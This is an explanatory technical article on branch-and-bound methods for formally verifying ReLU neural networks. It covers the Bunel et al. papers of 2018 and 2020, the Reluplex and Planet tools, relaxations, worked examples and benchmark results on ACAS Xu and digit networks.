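# Branch-and-bound verification of piecewise linear neural networks: the Oxford and DeepMind papers of 2018 and 2020

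## How neural networks were verified in 2017

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a stated rule for every input in some region. The rule might be that small changes to a photograph never change the network's label for it, or that a collision-avoidance system never reports a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead. A verifier is a program that either proves the rule holds or finds a counterexample, an input for which it fails.

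Two papers from the University of Oxford and DeepMind recast existing verifiers as forms of branch and bound, an old search technique from optimization, and used this view to build faster ones. The first, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), is *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Rudy Bunel, Ilker Turkaslan, Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar worked at Oxford, and Pushmeet Kohli worked at DeepMind. Kumar was also at the Alan Turing Institute. The second, by Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), is *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, a much longer journal article. It has the same five authors plus Jingyue Lu of Oxford's statistics department, who shares first authorship with Bunel. In it, the six acknowledge grants from the European Research Council and Britain's Engineering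 and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), including a joint EPSRC/MURI award, and thank the Royal Academy of Engineering and the company FiveAI.

The practical case for proof is clearest in aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a problem for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many leave gaps between the test points where a network can give a bad answer.

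### From a rule to a minimum

A verification problem consists of a network that computes a function f, a bounded region C of inputs, and a property P of the output. The task is to show that P holds for f(x) at every x in C. For example, to verify that a network is robust to small changes in an image with a known label, C is the set of images whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε, and P is the property that the known label scores higher than every other label. C contains infinitely many images, so testing a sample of them cannot prove that P holds for all of them.

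Both Oxford papers cover only piecewise linear networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, written x̂, and usually applies the ReLU function, max(x̂, 0). The ReLU is *blocked* when x̂ is negative, outputting 0, and *passing* when x̂ is positive, outputting x̂. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, so the input region divides into polyhedra with one linear function on each. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, preserve this structure, but smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid do not.

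Bunel and colleagues convert every property to one standard form. If the property is a linear inequality on the outputs, c·f(x) > b, they append a neuron with weights c and bias −b, so that the new output is c·f(x) − b. The property is true exactly when the minimum of that output over the input set C is positive. If the minimum is zero or less, any input that attains it is a counterexample.

A compound property can also be expressed as a single output. For inequalities joined by "or", a max-pooling layer takes the maximum of their outputs. The same kind of layer can compute the minimum, which is needed for inequalities joined by "and", because the minimum is minus the maximum of the negatives. For a classifier of handwritten digits, robustness is nine inequalities joined by "and", and the single output is the correct digit's score minus the highest score among the other nine. Max-pooling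 can itself be written with ReLUs, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − l, 0) + l, where l is any lower bound on x₂.

This lets one procedure handle properties that Katz and colleagues had to break into separate queries, though it doesn't make the problem easier. The value of the minimum also gives the margin by which a true property holds.

The 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues divides verification methods into three kinds. *Unsound* methods can disprove some false properties but cannot prove true ones. For example, a search for misclassified images may find none even if some exist. *Incomplete* methods can only prove some true properties. They typically compute a lower bound on the minimum, and a negative bound leaves the property undecided. *Complete* methods can decide every property, given enough time, and the two papers deal only with these.

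Verification can take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof builds a network from a 3-SAT formula, a standard hard problem in which each clause contains three true-or-false terms and at least one of them must be true. With terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ equal to 0 or 1, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) for each clause, which is 1 if any term is 1 and otherwise 0. Extra ReLUs keep the continuous inputs close to 0 or 1. A last neuron adds up the clause values, and its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

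The ReLUs make the problem difficult. Without them it would be a linear program (LP), the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints, which solvers handle efficiently. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of blocked and passing states, and each combination is a separate linear program. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

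### Handing the problem to a general solver

One response is to write the ReLUs in a language that commercial optimization software already accepts. A mixed integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Both Oxford papers use an encoding by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, which needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input x̂ of each ReLU. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU could be in either state, and a variable δ, equal to 0 or 1, records which. The output x then satisfies four inequalities:

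- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ x̂
- x ≤ u·δ and x ≤ x̂ − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the third inequality becomes x ≤ 0, so x is 0 and the ReLU is blocked. When δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes x ≤ x̂, so x equals x̂ and the ReLU is passing.

Interval arithmetic can provide the limits. The lower limit of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. The upper limit is calculated the opposite way. Repeating this layer by layer gives l and u for every neuron with very little computation, though the limits grow looser with depth.

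### Reluplex and Planet

Two verifiers built specifically for neural networks appeared in 2017. Both came from the field of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), whose solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised procedure for a subject such as arithmetic. In SMT terms, a verification problem is *satisfiable*, or SAT, when a counterexample exists, so SAT means the property is false and UNSAT means it is true.

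Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as two variables and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent. Simplex steps first repair any value that lies outside its limits. The algorithm then picks a ReLU whose output does not equal max(x̂, 0) and changes one of the two variables to match the other. This may push another variable out of its limits, and the process then repeats. If every constraint holds at once, the current values are a counterexample. If the linear constraints alone have no solution, no counterexample exists.

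These repairs can repeat without making progress, so Reluplex counts how many each ReLU has needed. When a ReLU reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is blocked and another where it is passing. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits often settled the state of all the rest.

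Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. One property required the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory to stay below a threshold when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. The splits nested 47 deep on average, far fewer than the 300 levels needed to split on every ReLU. This was slow, but the networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

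Planet, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), searches directly over the states of the neurons. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints, assigns "blocked" or "passing" to one ReLU after another. Before each new choice, an LP solver checks whether any point is compatible with the choices so far, using a linear approximation for the ReLUs not yet assigned. If none is, no completion of those choices can work, so the SAT solver records a clause that rules out that combination.

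A clause that names three neurons excludes far more of the search than one that names thirty, so Planet shortens its clauses. It loosens each choice slightly, finds which ones must be relaxed for a solution to exist, and keeps a subset that conflicts on its own. After each choice, it also passes the limits forward and backward through the network, which often fixes the states of more neurons without solving an LP. Once every neuron has a state, the LP is exact, and any solution to it is a counterexample. Unlike Reluplex, Planet accepts max-pooling layers directly.

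Ehlers tested Planet on a small digit classifier with 95% accuracy. In under two minutes, Planet proved that changing pixel intensities by up to 8%, with the border pixels held constant, could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it had not finished after four hours.

### Two relaxations

Both tools save work by using a relaxation to discard parts of the search early. A relaxation is an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Its minimum is never above the true minimum. If the relaxation has no counterexample, the network has none either.

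For a ReLU that could be in either state, both tools keep the constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≥ x̂. They differ in the upper limit on the output:

- Reluplex: x ≤ u
- Planet: x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l)

Planet's upper limit is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with the other two constraints, it encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Reluplex's upper limit is the horizontal line at height u. With l = −4 and u = 4, Planet's region has area 8 and Reluplex's has area 24. At x̂ = 0, where the true output is 0, Planet allows outputs up to 2 and Reluplex up to 4.

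The MIP encoding also gives Planet's line if δ can take any value between 0 and 1. One of the encoding's two upper limits on x rises with δ and the other falls, so x can reach its highest value where they meet, at δ = (x̂ − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value into x ≤ u·δ gives Planet's formula.

### A worked example

The Oxford papers illustrate all this on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

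y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs range over [−2, 2], and the property to prove is y > −5. The two ReLUs have inputs â = x₁ + x₂ and b̂ = −x₁ − x₂, and outputs a and b. One ReLU is blocked whenever the other is passing, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Its true minimum is −4, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with a margin of 1.

Interval arithmetic bounds â and b̂ within [−4, 4], so a and b lie in [0, 4] and y is at least −8. This is too weak to prove the required bound of −5. Reluplex's relaxation does no better, because its upper bounds a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4 allow both outputs to be 4 at once. Planet's constraints are a ≤ (â + 4)/2 and b ≤ (b̂ + 4)/2. Since â + b̂ = 0, adding these constraints gives a + b ≤ 4. Therefore y ≥ −4, which proves the property without any splits.

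The preprint of the 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues gives Planet's refined lower bound here as −3. That cannot be right, because the output reaches −4, but the error does not change the conclusion.

Reluplex has to search. It looks for a counterexample, so it adds the constraint y ≤ −5 and starts with every variable at zero. The papers print its first steps:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | â | a | b̂ | b | y |
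|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair linear constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| Repair the second ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 |
| Repair linear constraints | −2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 |

In the last row a is 1 although â is −4, so the first ReLU is still violated. Setting a to 0 would raise y to −4 and break y ≤ −5 again. The printed run stops there, but splitting on the first ReLU is enough to finish it. If that ReLU is blocked, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. If it is passing, b̂ cannot be positive, so b is 0 and again y ≥ −4. There is no counterexample, since both cases rule out y ≤ −5.

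Planet's advantage on this network is partly luck. Its relaxation also reaches −4 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, with a = b = 2, where the real output is 0. In larger networks, such impossible points usually make the bound lower than the true minimum, so Planet has to split as well.

### No common test

A tighter relaxation takes longer to solve, and a better search may make up for a looser relaxation, so only experiments could show which tool was faster. The published experiments did not show this. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, on eight simple, satisfiable properties of ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex solved all eight within the four-hour limit. Gurobi solved three, and no SMT solver solved more than two.

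Ehlers used a different network, which predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and compared Planet with Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices on 500 problems. Planet was far faster than either solver without Planet's linear constraints. When Gurobi was given those constraints, it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Ehlers attributed this to Gurobi's heavy optimization, since Planet ran on a less optimized free LP solver. The result also suggests that much of Planet's speed came from the relaxation rather than the search, and that the constraints Gurobi was given may partly explain its poor results in the Reluplex tests.

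Neither the Reluplex paper nor the Planet paper compared the two tools. They used different input formats, and the collision network from the Planet paper contained a max-pooling layer that Reluplex could not handle directly. For the 2018 paper, Bunel and colleagues wrote converters in both directions and combined the existing test problems with new ones in a single collection. They presented the results as the first experimental comparison of the existing verification algorithms.

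## The 2018 paper: existing verifiers as branch and bound

The 2018 paper began as a comparison of tools. Bunel and colleagues released a first version in November 2017, titled *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks Verification: A comparative study*, and submitted it to ICLR 2018. They released a revised version in May 2018, which appeared at NeurIPS that December. The public code, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, still has the old title and offers branch and bound as one way to verify a network, alongside mixed integer programming, Reluplex and Planet. In the NeurIPS version, Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound.

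### The algorithm

Branch and bound dates from 1960, when Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published it as a way to solve optimization problems with whole-number variables. To find the minimum of a network's output, it maintains two numbers. The global upper bound is the lowest output found so far at a real input, and the global lower bound is a value that the output provably never goes below. The algorithm narrows the gap between them as follows:

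1. Put the whole problem on a list. Set the global upper bound to +∞ and the global lower bound to −∞.
2. Take one problem off the list and split it into parts that together cover it.
3. For each part, compute an upper and a lower bound on its minimum. Running the network on any input in the part gives an upper bound, and a relaxation gives a lower bound.
4. If the part's upper bound is below the global one, make it the new global upper bound, and delete every listed problem that can no longer contain the minimum.
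5. Add the part to the list only if its lower bound is below the global upper bound.
6. Set the global lower bound to the lowest lower bound on the list. Stop if the two global bounds differ by less than a small ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so the global upper bound starts at 0 instead of +∞, and the algorithm discards any part whose lower bound is positive. If it finds an input with a negative output, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. If no parts remain, the property is true.

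This description leaves open which problem to take next, how to split it and how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues classify Reluplex and Planet by how they make these choices:

| Tool | Search order | Branching rule | Bounding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | No priority among the remaining parts | Split a ReLU into blocked and passing, choosing one that has needed many repairs | Lower: relaxation with x ≤ u. Upper: repair violated ReLUs until all are consistent |
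| Planet | No priority among the remaining parts | Split a ReLU into blocked and passing, with no rule for which comes first | Lower: triangle relaxation. Upper: none until every ReLU has a state |

Reluplex's upper bound is the least obvious entry. Reluplex never computes one as a number, but its repairs are a search for an input whose output is zero or less, and finding one ends the run. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Bunel and colleagues was not sure that this fit naturally into branch and bound. The reviewer wrote that local search solvers work by keeping a complete assignment and changing values to satisfy more constraints, and that optimization researchers put such solvers in a different class from branch and bound. The classification still holds for the part of Reluplex that makes it complete, since only the splits guarantee that it finishes.

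The table also leaves out conflict analysis, which both older tools use to find combinations of splits that can never lead to a counterexample. The algorithm above has no such step, so the group's own methods, which follow it closely, lack it too.

### Three changes

The first change concerns the intermediate bounds, the limits l and u on each hidden neuron's input that determine the shape of its triangle. Planet builds one linear approximation of the whole network. But after a split, the inputs cover a smaller region, so many neurons have a narrower range and their triangles could be smaller. Bunel and colleagues therefore recompute every l and u for each new part and rebuild the relaxation from them. They work layer by layer, using an LP solver to find the minimum and maximum of each neuron's input given the constraints on earlier layers. To test the benefit, they shrank a region around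 the point where a network's output is lowest and compared the lower bounds with and without rebuilding. Rebuilding raised the bounds on a shallow network and made a larger difference on a deep one.

This takes a lot of computation. An ACAS network has 300 hidden neurons, so each part can require solving about 600 linear programs before the one that bounds the output.

The second change is to split the input region instead of a ReLU. BaB-input, labeled "BaB" in the results, cuts the region in half along its longest edge. Each half is again a box, with a lower and an upper limit on every input, and these tighter limits give tighter bounds at every layer. The group also tested reluBaB, which splits ReLUs as Planet does but recomputes all the bounds. Bunel and colleagues specify in the 2020 paper that reluBaB always splits the first unfixed ReLU in the first layer that has one.

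The third change, in a method called BaBSB, is a better way to choose which input to cut. Trying every cut with the full LP procedure would take far too long, so BaBSB uses a bound that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had developed for robust optimization, which is looser than the LP's but much faster to compute. Every linear minimization problem has a companion maximization problem, its dual, and any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter found a quick way to construct such a solution for Planet's relaxation.

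BaBSB computes this bound for both halves of every possible cut, so a network with five inputs needs ten estimates. It scores each cut by the worse of its two halves and makes the cut with the best score. The LP solver then computes the actual bounds for the chosen halves, so a poor estimate can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

All three methods take the part with the lowest lower bound first and look for counterexamples by running the network on random inputs from each part.

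Bunel and colleagues also suggested two extensions that they did not test. The first was a stronger relaxation that constrains groups of ReLUs jointly, instead of treating each one separately as Planet's does. The second was to apply branch and bound to networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which could work given a suitable way to bound those functions. Reluplex, Planet and the MIP encoding all require the network to be piecewise linear.

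### A worked example

The following network does not come from either paper, but it is small enough to solve by hand:

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property to prove is y > −2.6. The true minimum of y is −2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.6.

At the start, both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2. Planet's upper limits on their outputs are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which add up to x₁ + 2. This is at most 3, so the relaxation gives y ≥ −3. That is not enough, and the problem has to be split. Counting the whole problem as the first node, ReLU splitting and input splitting both need five:

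| Node | ReLU splitting | Lower bound on y | Input splitting | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole problem | −3 | Whole problem | −3 |
| 2 | First ReLU blocked | −2 | x₁ ≤ 0 | −1.33 |
| 3 | First ReLU passing | −3 | x₁ ≥ 0 | −2.67 |
| 4 | First passing, second blocked | −2 | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | Both passing | −2 | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −2.5 |

With ReLU splitting, node 2 blocks the first ReLU. Only the second remains, and its output is at most 2, which settles the node. In node 3 the first ReLU contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, but the second still has its loose limit. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the relaxation allows outputs of 2 and 1, so the bound stays at −3. Splitting the second ReLU removes the remaining looseness. Then y is −(x₁ + x₂) if that ReLU is blocked and −2x₁ if it is passing, and neither can go below −2.

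Input splitting improves the bound because the limits on the ReLU inputs are recomputed. When x₁ ≥ 0, both inputs lie between −1 and 2, and the new triangles raise the bound from −3 to −2.67, just short of −2.6. Splitting on x₂ as well ensures that one of the two ReLUs is never blocked, which raises the bound to −2.5.

Without recomputation, input splitting would never finish. The combined limit would remain x₁ + 2, so every box containing a point with x₁ = 1 would keep a lower bound of −3, however small it became.

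The two trees are the same size only because the property holds by a comfortable margin. ReLU splitting reaches the exact minimum in five nodes, so the same tree would also prove y > −2.01. Input splitting would need more cuts even to prove y > −2.4.

The order of the cuts also affects the size of the proof. Cutting x₂ first leaves both halves with a bound of −2.67, and the proof then takes seven nodes. BaBSB's rule would score both cuts equally, because the worse half has a bound of −2.67 whichever input is cut first. Bunel and colleagues note that the score could instead be the better half's bound or the product of the two bounds. Using the better half would favour cutting x₁ first here, because its bound is −1.33, compared with −2.67 for x₂.

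### The tests

Bunel and colleagues ran every method on a single processor core with 20 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per property. If a tool returned a counterexample that failed when they ran the network on it, they counted the property as unsolved, even if it really was false. The three test sets measured different things:

- **CollisionDetection** contains 500 properties of the small vehicle-collision network that Ehlers had used for Planet. They come from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. Some therefore lie very close to the border between true and false, which makes the set a test of numerical accuracy.
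- **ACAS** contains 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and tests how well a method copes with depth.
- **PCAMNIST** contains 27 problems that the group built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks judge whether a digit is odd or even. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, and its property is true with a margin of 1,000. Each other problem changes the number of inputs, the width, the depth or the margin.

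The group also tested Gurobi in two ways. MIPplanet uses the mixed integer encoding with intermediate bounds from Planet's relaxation. BlackBox gives Gurobi the network's equations directly and leaves the rest to the solver.

On CollisionDetection, the new methods had no advantage. Most solvers settled every property within about 10 seconds, and Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were especially fast. reluBaB was much slower, and BlackBox returned several invalid counterexamples. On a network this shallow, a simple search finishes so quickly that careful bounding takes more time than it saves.

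The result was reversed on the deeper ACAS networks. BaBSB solved 185 of the 188 properties (98.40%) within one hour, while Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 (79.26%) in two hours. The "two orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract comes from this comparison and refers to the time BaBSB needed to match Reluplex's two-hour success rate. A hundredth of two hours is 72 seconds, but the introduction has "almost" two orders, so the actual time was probably somewhat longer. The figure applies only to ACAS and is not an average speedup per property.

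On 20 of the ACAS properties, the group also measured how long each method spent on a node. The last column below gives the number of nodes each could explore in two hours at that speed:

| Method | Average time per node | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB-input | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
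| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4.8 million |

BaBSB spent about 1,200 times as long on a node as Planet did, and still solved more properties because it needed far fewer nodes.

To find which change mattered most, Bunel and colleagues compared methods that differ in one component. BaBSB differs from BaB-input only in how it chooses each split. This change reduced the number of nodes about tenfold and accounts for a large part of BaBSB's lead. BaB-input and reluBaB performed similarly, so splitting inputs instead of ReLUs helped little by itself. It helped indirectly by keeping every part of the input domain a simple box, as in robust optimization, so that Wong and Kolter's fast bound applies.

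The group credited the rest of the improvement to recomputing the bounds, because reluBaB did much better than Planet with the same type of split and the same relaxation. This is the weakest of the three comparisons, since the two programs differ in other ways. reluBaB takes the least promising bound first and samples random inputs for counterexamples, while Planet does neither. The sampling probably mattered a good deal. In the 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues separate the ACAS results into true and false properties. Planet solved none of the false ones, while the group's methods were very fast on them, a difference that tighter lower bounds cannot fully explain.

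Reluplex and Planet also used a different LP solver, the free GLPK, while all the other methods used Gurobi. The 2020 paper warns readers to keep this "key difference" in mind, because Gurobi may be faster. However, the older tools were written in C++ and the group's in Python, which is usually slower. Gurobi alone cannot explain BaBSB's lead, since MIPplanet also used it and solved fewer ACAS properties than Reluplex. But the size of BaBSB's lead over Reluplex is uncertain, and the comparisons among the group's own three methods are more reliable.

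On PCAMNIST, all the methods showed similar trends. Problems became harder with more inputs and wider layers. Properties that were true or false by a large margin were easy, and those close to the border between true and false were much harder. Bunel and colleagues took this as a sign that some properties are hard for any solver. That conclusion is tentative because there were only 27 problems, and the 2020 paper advises caution about generalizing from the set.

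### The reviewers' objections

The reviewer who questioned the treatment of Reluplex was lukewarm about the paper overall. The reviewer wrote that the branch-and-bound algorithm was "very standard" in discrete optimization and that only its application to network verification was new. This is a fair description of the algorithm, but the framework was useful in practice because it made it easy to see, for example, that a bound designed for robust optimization could also guide a verifier's splits.

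The same reviewer was disturbed by BlackBox's invalid counterexamples, which appeared in the plot for about 12% of the CollisionDetection properties. Numerical errors are common in optimization, but the reviewer called a rate above 10% "unheard of". The reviewer suspected that the treatment of zero was the cause. A MIP solver cannot express "strictly less than zero", so it might accept an input whose output is exactly zero, and a tiny rounding error could make that input invalid. The reviewer suggested requiring an output of −0.001 or less.

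An appendix to the 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues supports this diagnosis. Solvers set to find any input with an output of zero or less stopped as soon as they reached zero. The encoding multiplies δ, the variable that records a ReLU's state, by large constants, which magnify the error when a solver accepts a value of δ very slightly off 0 or 1. The paper instead had the solver minimize the output and stop only at a negative value. With this change, MIPplanet and BlackBox solved all 500 properties correctly.

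The main text describes BlackBox as already minimizing the output, yet reports errors for it. The main plot may show the version without minimization. All of BlackBox's errors were on properties that were false, so its verdicts were correct and only the inputs it gave as counterexamples were wrong. No method made errors on the ACAS tests.

A second reviewer of the paper by Bunel and colleagues liked the framework and called the code release a "huge" bonus, but thought the experiments were too narrow. Optimization researchers had already developed many branching rules, and the group had tried only a few. The reviewer pointed to SCIP, a fast solver with many such rules built in, which would have made a broader comparison easy. The objection is especially strong because the choice of split made a large difference in the group's own experiments.

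The third reviewer was the most positive and asked mainly for larger networks. BaBSB's method of choosing a cut was unlikely to help with those, since it needs two estimates for every input, which means ten for an ACAS network and 1,568 for a network that takes 28-by-28-pixel images.

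## The 2020 paper: choosing which neuron to split

BaBSB's way of choosing a cut is too slow for image networks, so the 2020 paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, adds a method for them called BaBSR (SR stands for "smart ReLU"). BaBSR splits ReLUs instead of inputs and ranks all the candidates in a single pass through the network.

### Why input splitting fails on images

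Choosing a cut takes computation, but Bunel and colleagues put more weight on the small share of possible splits that are on inputs. The larger of their two image networks has 784 inputs but 4,804 ReLUs, and any unfixed ReLU can be split. Halving the range of one pixel also achieves little, since the other 783 can still vary, whereas fixing a ReLU removes its triangle from the relaxation.

ReLU splitting has its own drawbacks. It can create a part that no input reaches, which never happens when the input region is cut into two boxes. It may also leave the bounds on earlier layers unchanged, while an input cut tightens the bounds at every layer.

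Planet and Reluplex offered little guidance on which ReLU to choose. In 2018 Shiqi Wang and colleagues published two more verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, which use gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes, to choose what to split. ReluVal splits inputs. It computes bounds by passing linear expressions in the inputs through the layers, instead of pairs of numbers, so that terms such as x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ can cancel. Neurify splits ReLUs and gets its bounds from an LP solver. A gradient measures a neuron's influence on the output, but splitting even a very influential neuron does little to raise the lower bound if its triangle is small.

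### A lower bound from one backward pass

BaBSR estimates the gain from a split with the same fast bound that BaBSB uses. Wong and Kolter (2017) introduced this bound in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, where they needed one fast enough to compute at every step of training. Their method works backward from the output and replaces each unfixed ReLU with a straight line.

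For each ReLU, let ν̂ be the amount by which the network's output falls when the ReLU's output x rises by 1. The method needs ν, the corresponding amount for the ReLU's input x̂:

- Blocked (u ≤ 0): ν = 0
- Passing (l ≥ 0): ν = ν̂
- Unfixed: ν = s·ν̂, where s = u/(u − l)

Here s is the slope of the top edge of Planet's triangle. If ν̂ is positive, a high x is the worst case, so the bound puts x on that edge, which has height h = −u·l/(u − l) at x̂ = 0. If ν̂ is negative, a low x is the worst case, so the bound uses the line s·x̂, which never rises above the ReLU. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid for this lower line. Wong and Kolter chose s because it makes the whole backward pass linear.

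The calculation starts at the output neuron with ν = −1. To move back a layer, it multiplies the ν values by the connecting weights and adds them up, which gives ν̂ for every neuron in the earlier layer. When it reaches the inputs, the lower bound is the sum of three parts:

- −ν·b for every neuron, where b is its bias, the constant in its weighted sum
- −h·ν̂ for every unfixed ReLU with a positive ν̂
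- −ν̂·x₀ for every input x₀, taken at its upper limit if ν̂ is positive and at its lower limit if ν̂ is negative

The 2020 paper gives the condition for the blocked case as u > 0. This is a slip, because Wong and Kolter's original condition requires both limits to be negative.

The same procedure computes the limits l and u. Starting with the first layer, it treats each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network. This gives the neuron's lower limit l, and reversing the signs gives its upper limit u.

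For the network y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the input to each ReLU lies between −2 and 2. Both ReLUs have ν̂ = 1, s = 0.5 and h = 1, and their triangles contribute −2 in total to the bound. Propagating back to the inputs gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the inputs contribute −1. The bound is therefore −3, which is no looser than the LP's in this small case.

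### The ReLU score

The most reliable way to choose a split would be to try each one and compute the bounds on both halves. Integer programming specialists call this full strong branching, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains. It is impractical for networks of this size because, even with the fast bound, each candidate needs two backward passes, for a total of up to 9,608 in a network with 4,804 ReLUs.

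BaBSR avoids this by looking only at the terms that belong to the neuron itself. Fixing a ReLU changes its ν from s·ν̂ to 0 if it is blocked and to ν̂ if it is passing, and in both cases the triangle's penalty disappears. If everything else stayed the same, the bound would rise by:

- Blocked: s·ν̂·b + h·max(ν̂, 0)
- Passing: (s − 1)·ν̂·b + h·max(ν̂, 0)

The score is the absolute value of the smaller of these two numbers, and BaBSR splits the ReLU with the highest score. One backward pass computes ν̂ for every neuron, so the number of candidates hardly affects the amount of computation.

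The table compares three neurons with ν̂ = 1 whose input ranges are equally wide:

| Limits (l, u) | Bias | Estimated gain if blocked | Estimated gain if passing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (−2, 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the first two neurons, BaBSR splits the one with limits (−2, 2). With no bias, the score is the height of the triangle at x̂ = 0 multiplied by ν̂. For a given width, the triangle is tallest when the range is centred on zero. The third neuron has the same triangle as the first, but its bias makes the gain differ between the two sides of the split, and the score uses only the smaller gain.

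The score leaves out the effect of a split on earlier layers. In the two-ReLU network above, both neurons score 1, so splitting either one should raise the bound from −3 to −2 in both halves. If the first ReLU is blocked, the bound does rise to −2. If it is passing, its ν doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the coefficients of the inputs become 1.5 and 0.5. The inputs then contribute −2 instead of −1, which cancels the gain and leaves the bound at −3.

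Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing in their experiments that when the weights in each layer are of similar size, the neuron's own terms usually account for most of the change. They do not prove this, but the method needs only a rough ranking. As with BaBSB, an LP solver then computes the actual bound on each half.

The score also behaves oddly for neurons with a negative ν̂. For these neurons, the triangle term is zero, and if the bias is nonzero, one of the two estimated gains is negative. With ν̂ = −1, limits of (−2, 2) and a bias of 1, the estimates are −0.5 and 0.5. The absolute value turns the predicted loss of 0.5 into a score of 0.5, so a larger predicted loss gives the neuron a higher priority.

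Two further rules cover cases where the score is unreliable. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer, the one whose weight matrix contains the most zeros, often improved the global bound very little. BaBSR therefore ignores that layer until the scores elsewhere are small. When all the scores are close to zero, the paper suggests picking a neuron at random, with a preference for the other layers. *Improved Branch and Bound* instead describes a backup score, h·max(ν̂, 0), the triangle term alone.

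### Loose bounds on purpose

On the larger image network, one LP takes more than two seconds to solve. After each split, the group's earlier methods recomputed both limits for every neuron by LP. At two seconds per LP, doing this for all 4,804 neurons would take over five hours per node, although the LPs for early layers are smaller and would finish sooner.

BaBSR gives up this precision. After a split, it sets one limit of the chosen ReLU to 0, then updates the other limits with interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method, keeping the better of the two results. It solves an LP only for the final bound on the output. This also lets BaBSR keep one LP model in memory and edit its constraints, whereas the earlier methods had to rebuild the model layer by layer at each node.

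BaBSR also uses the LP to search for counterexamples. The LP's solution includes an input at which the relaxed output is lowest, and BaBSR runs the real network on that input. The earlier methods tried random inputs, which are less likely to land in a small region of failures when the input has 784 pixels.

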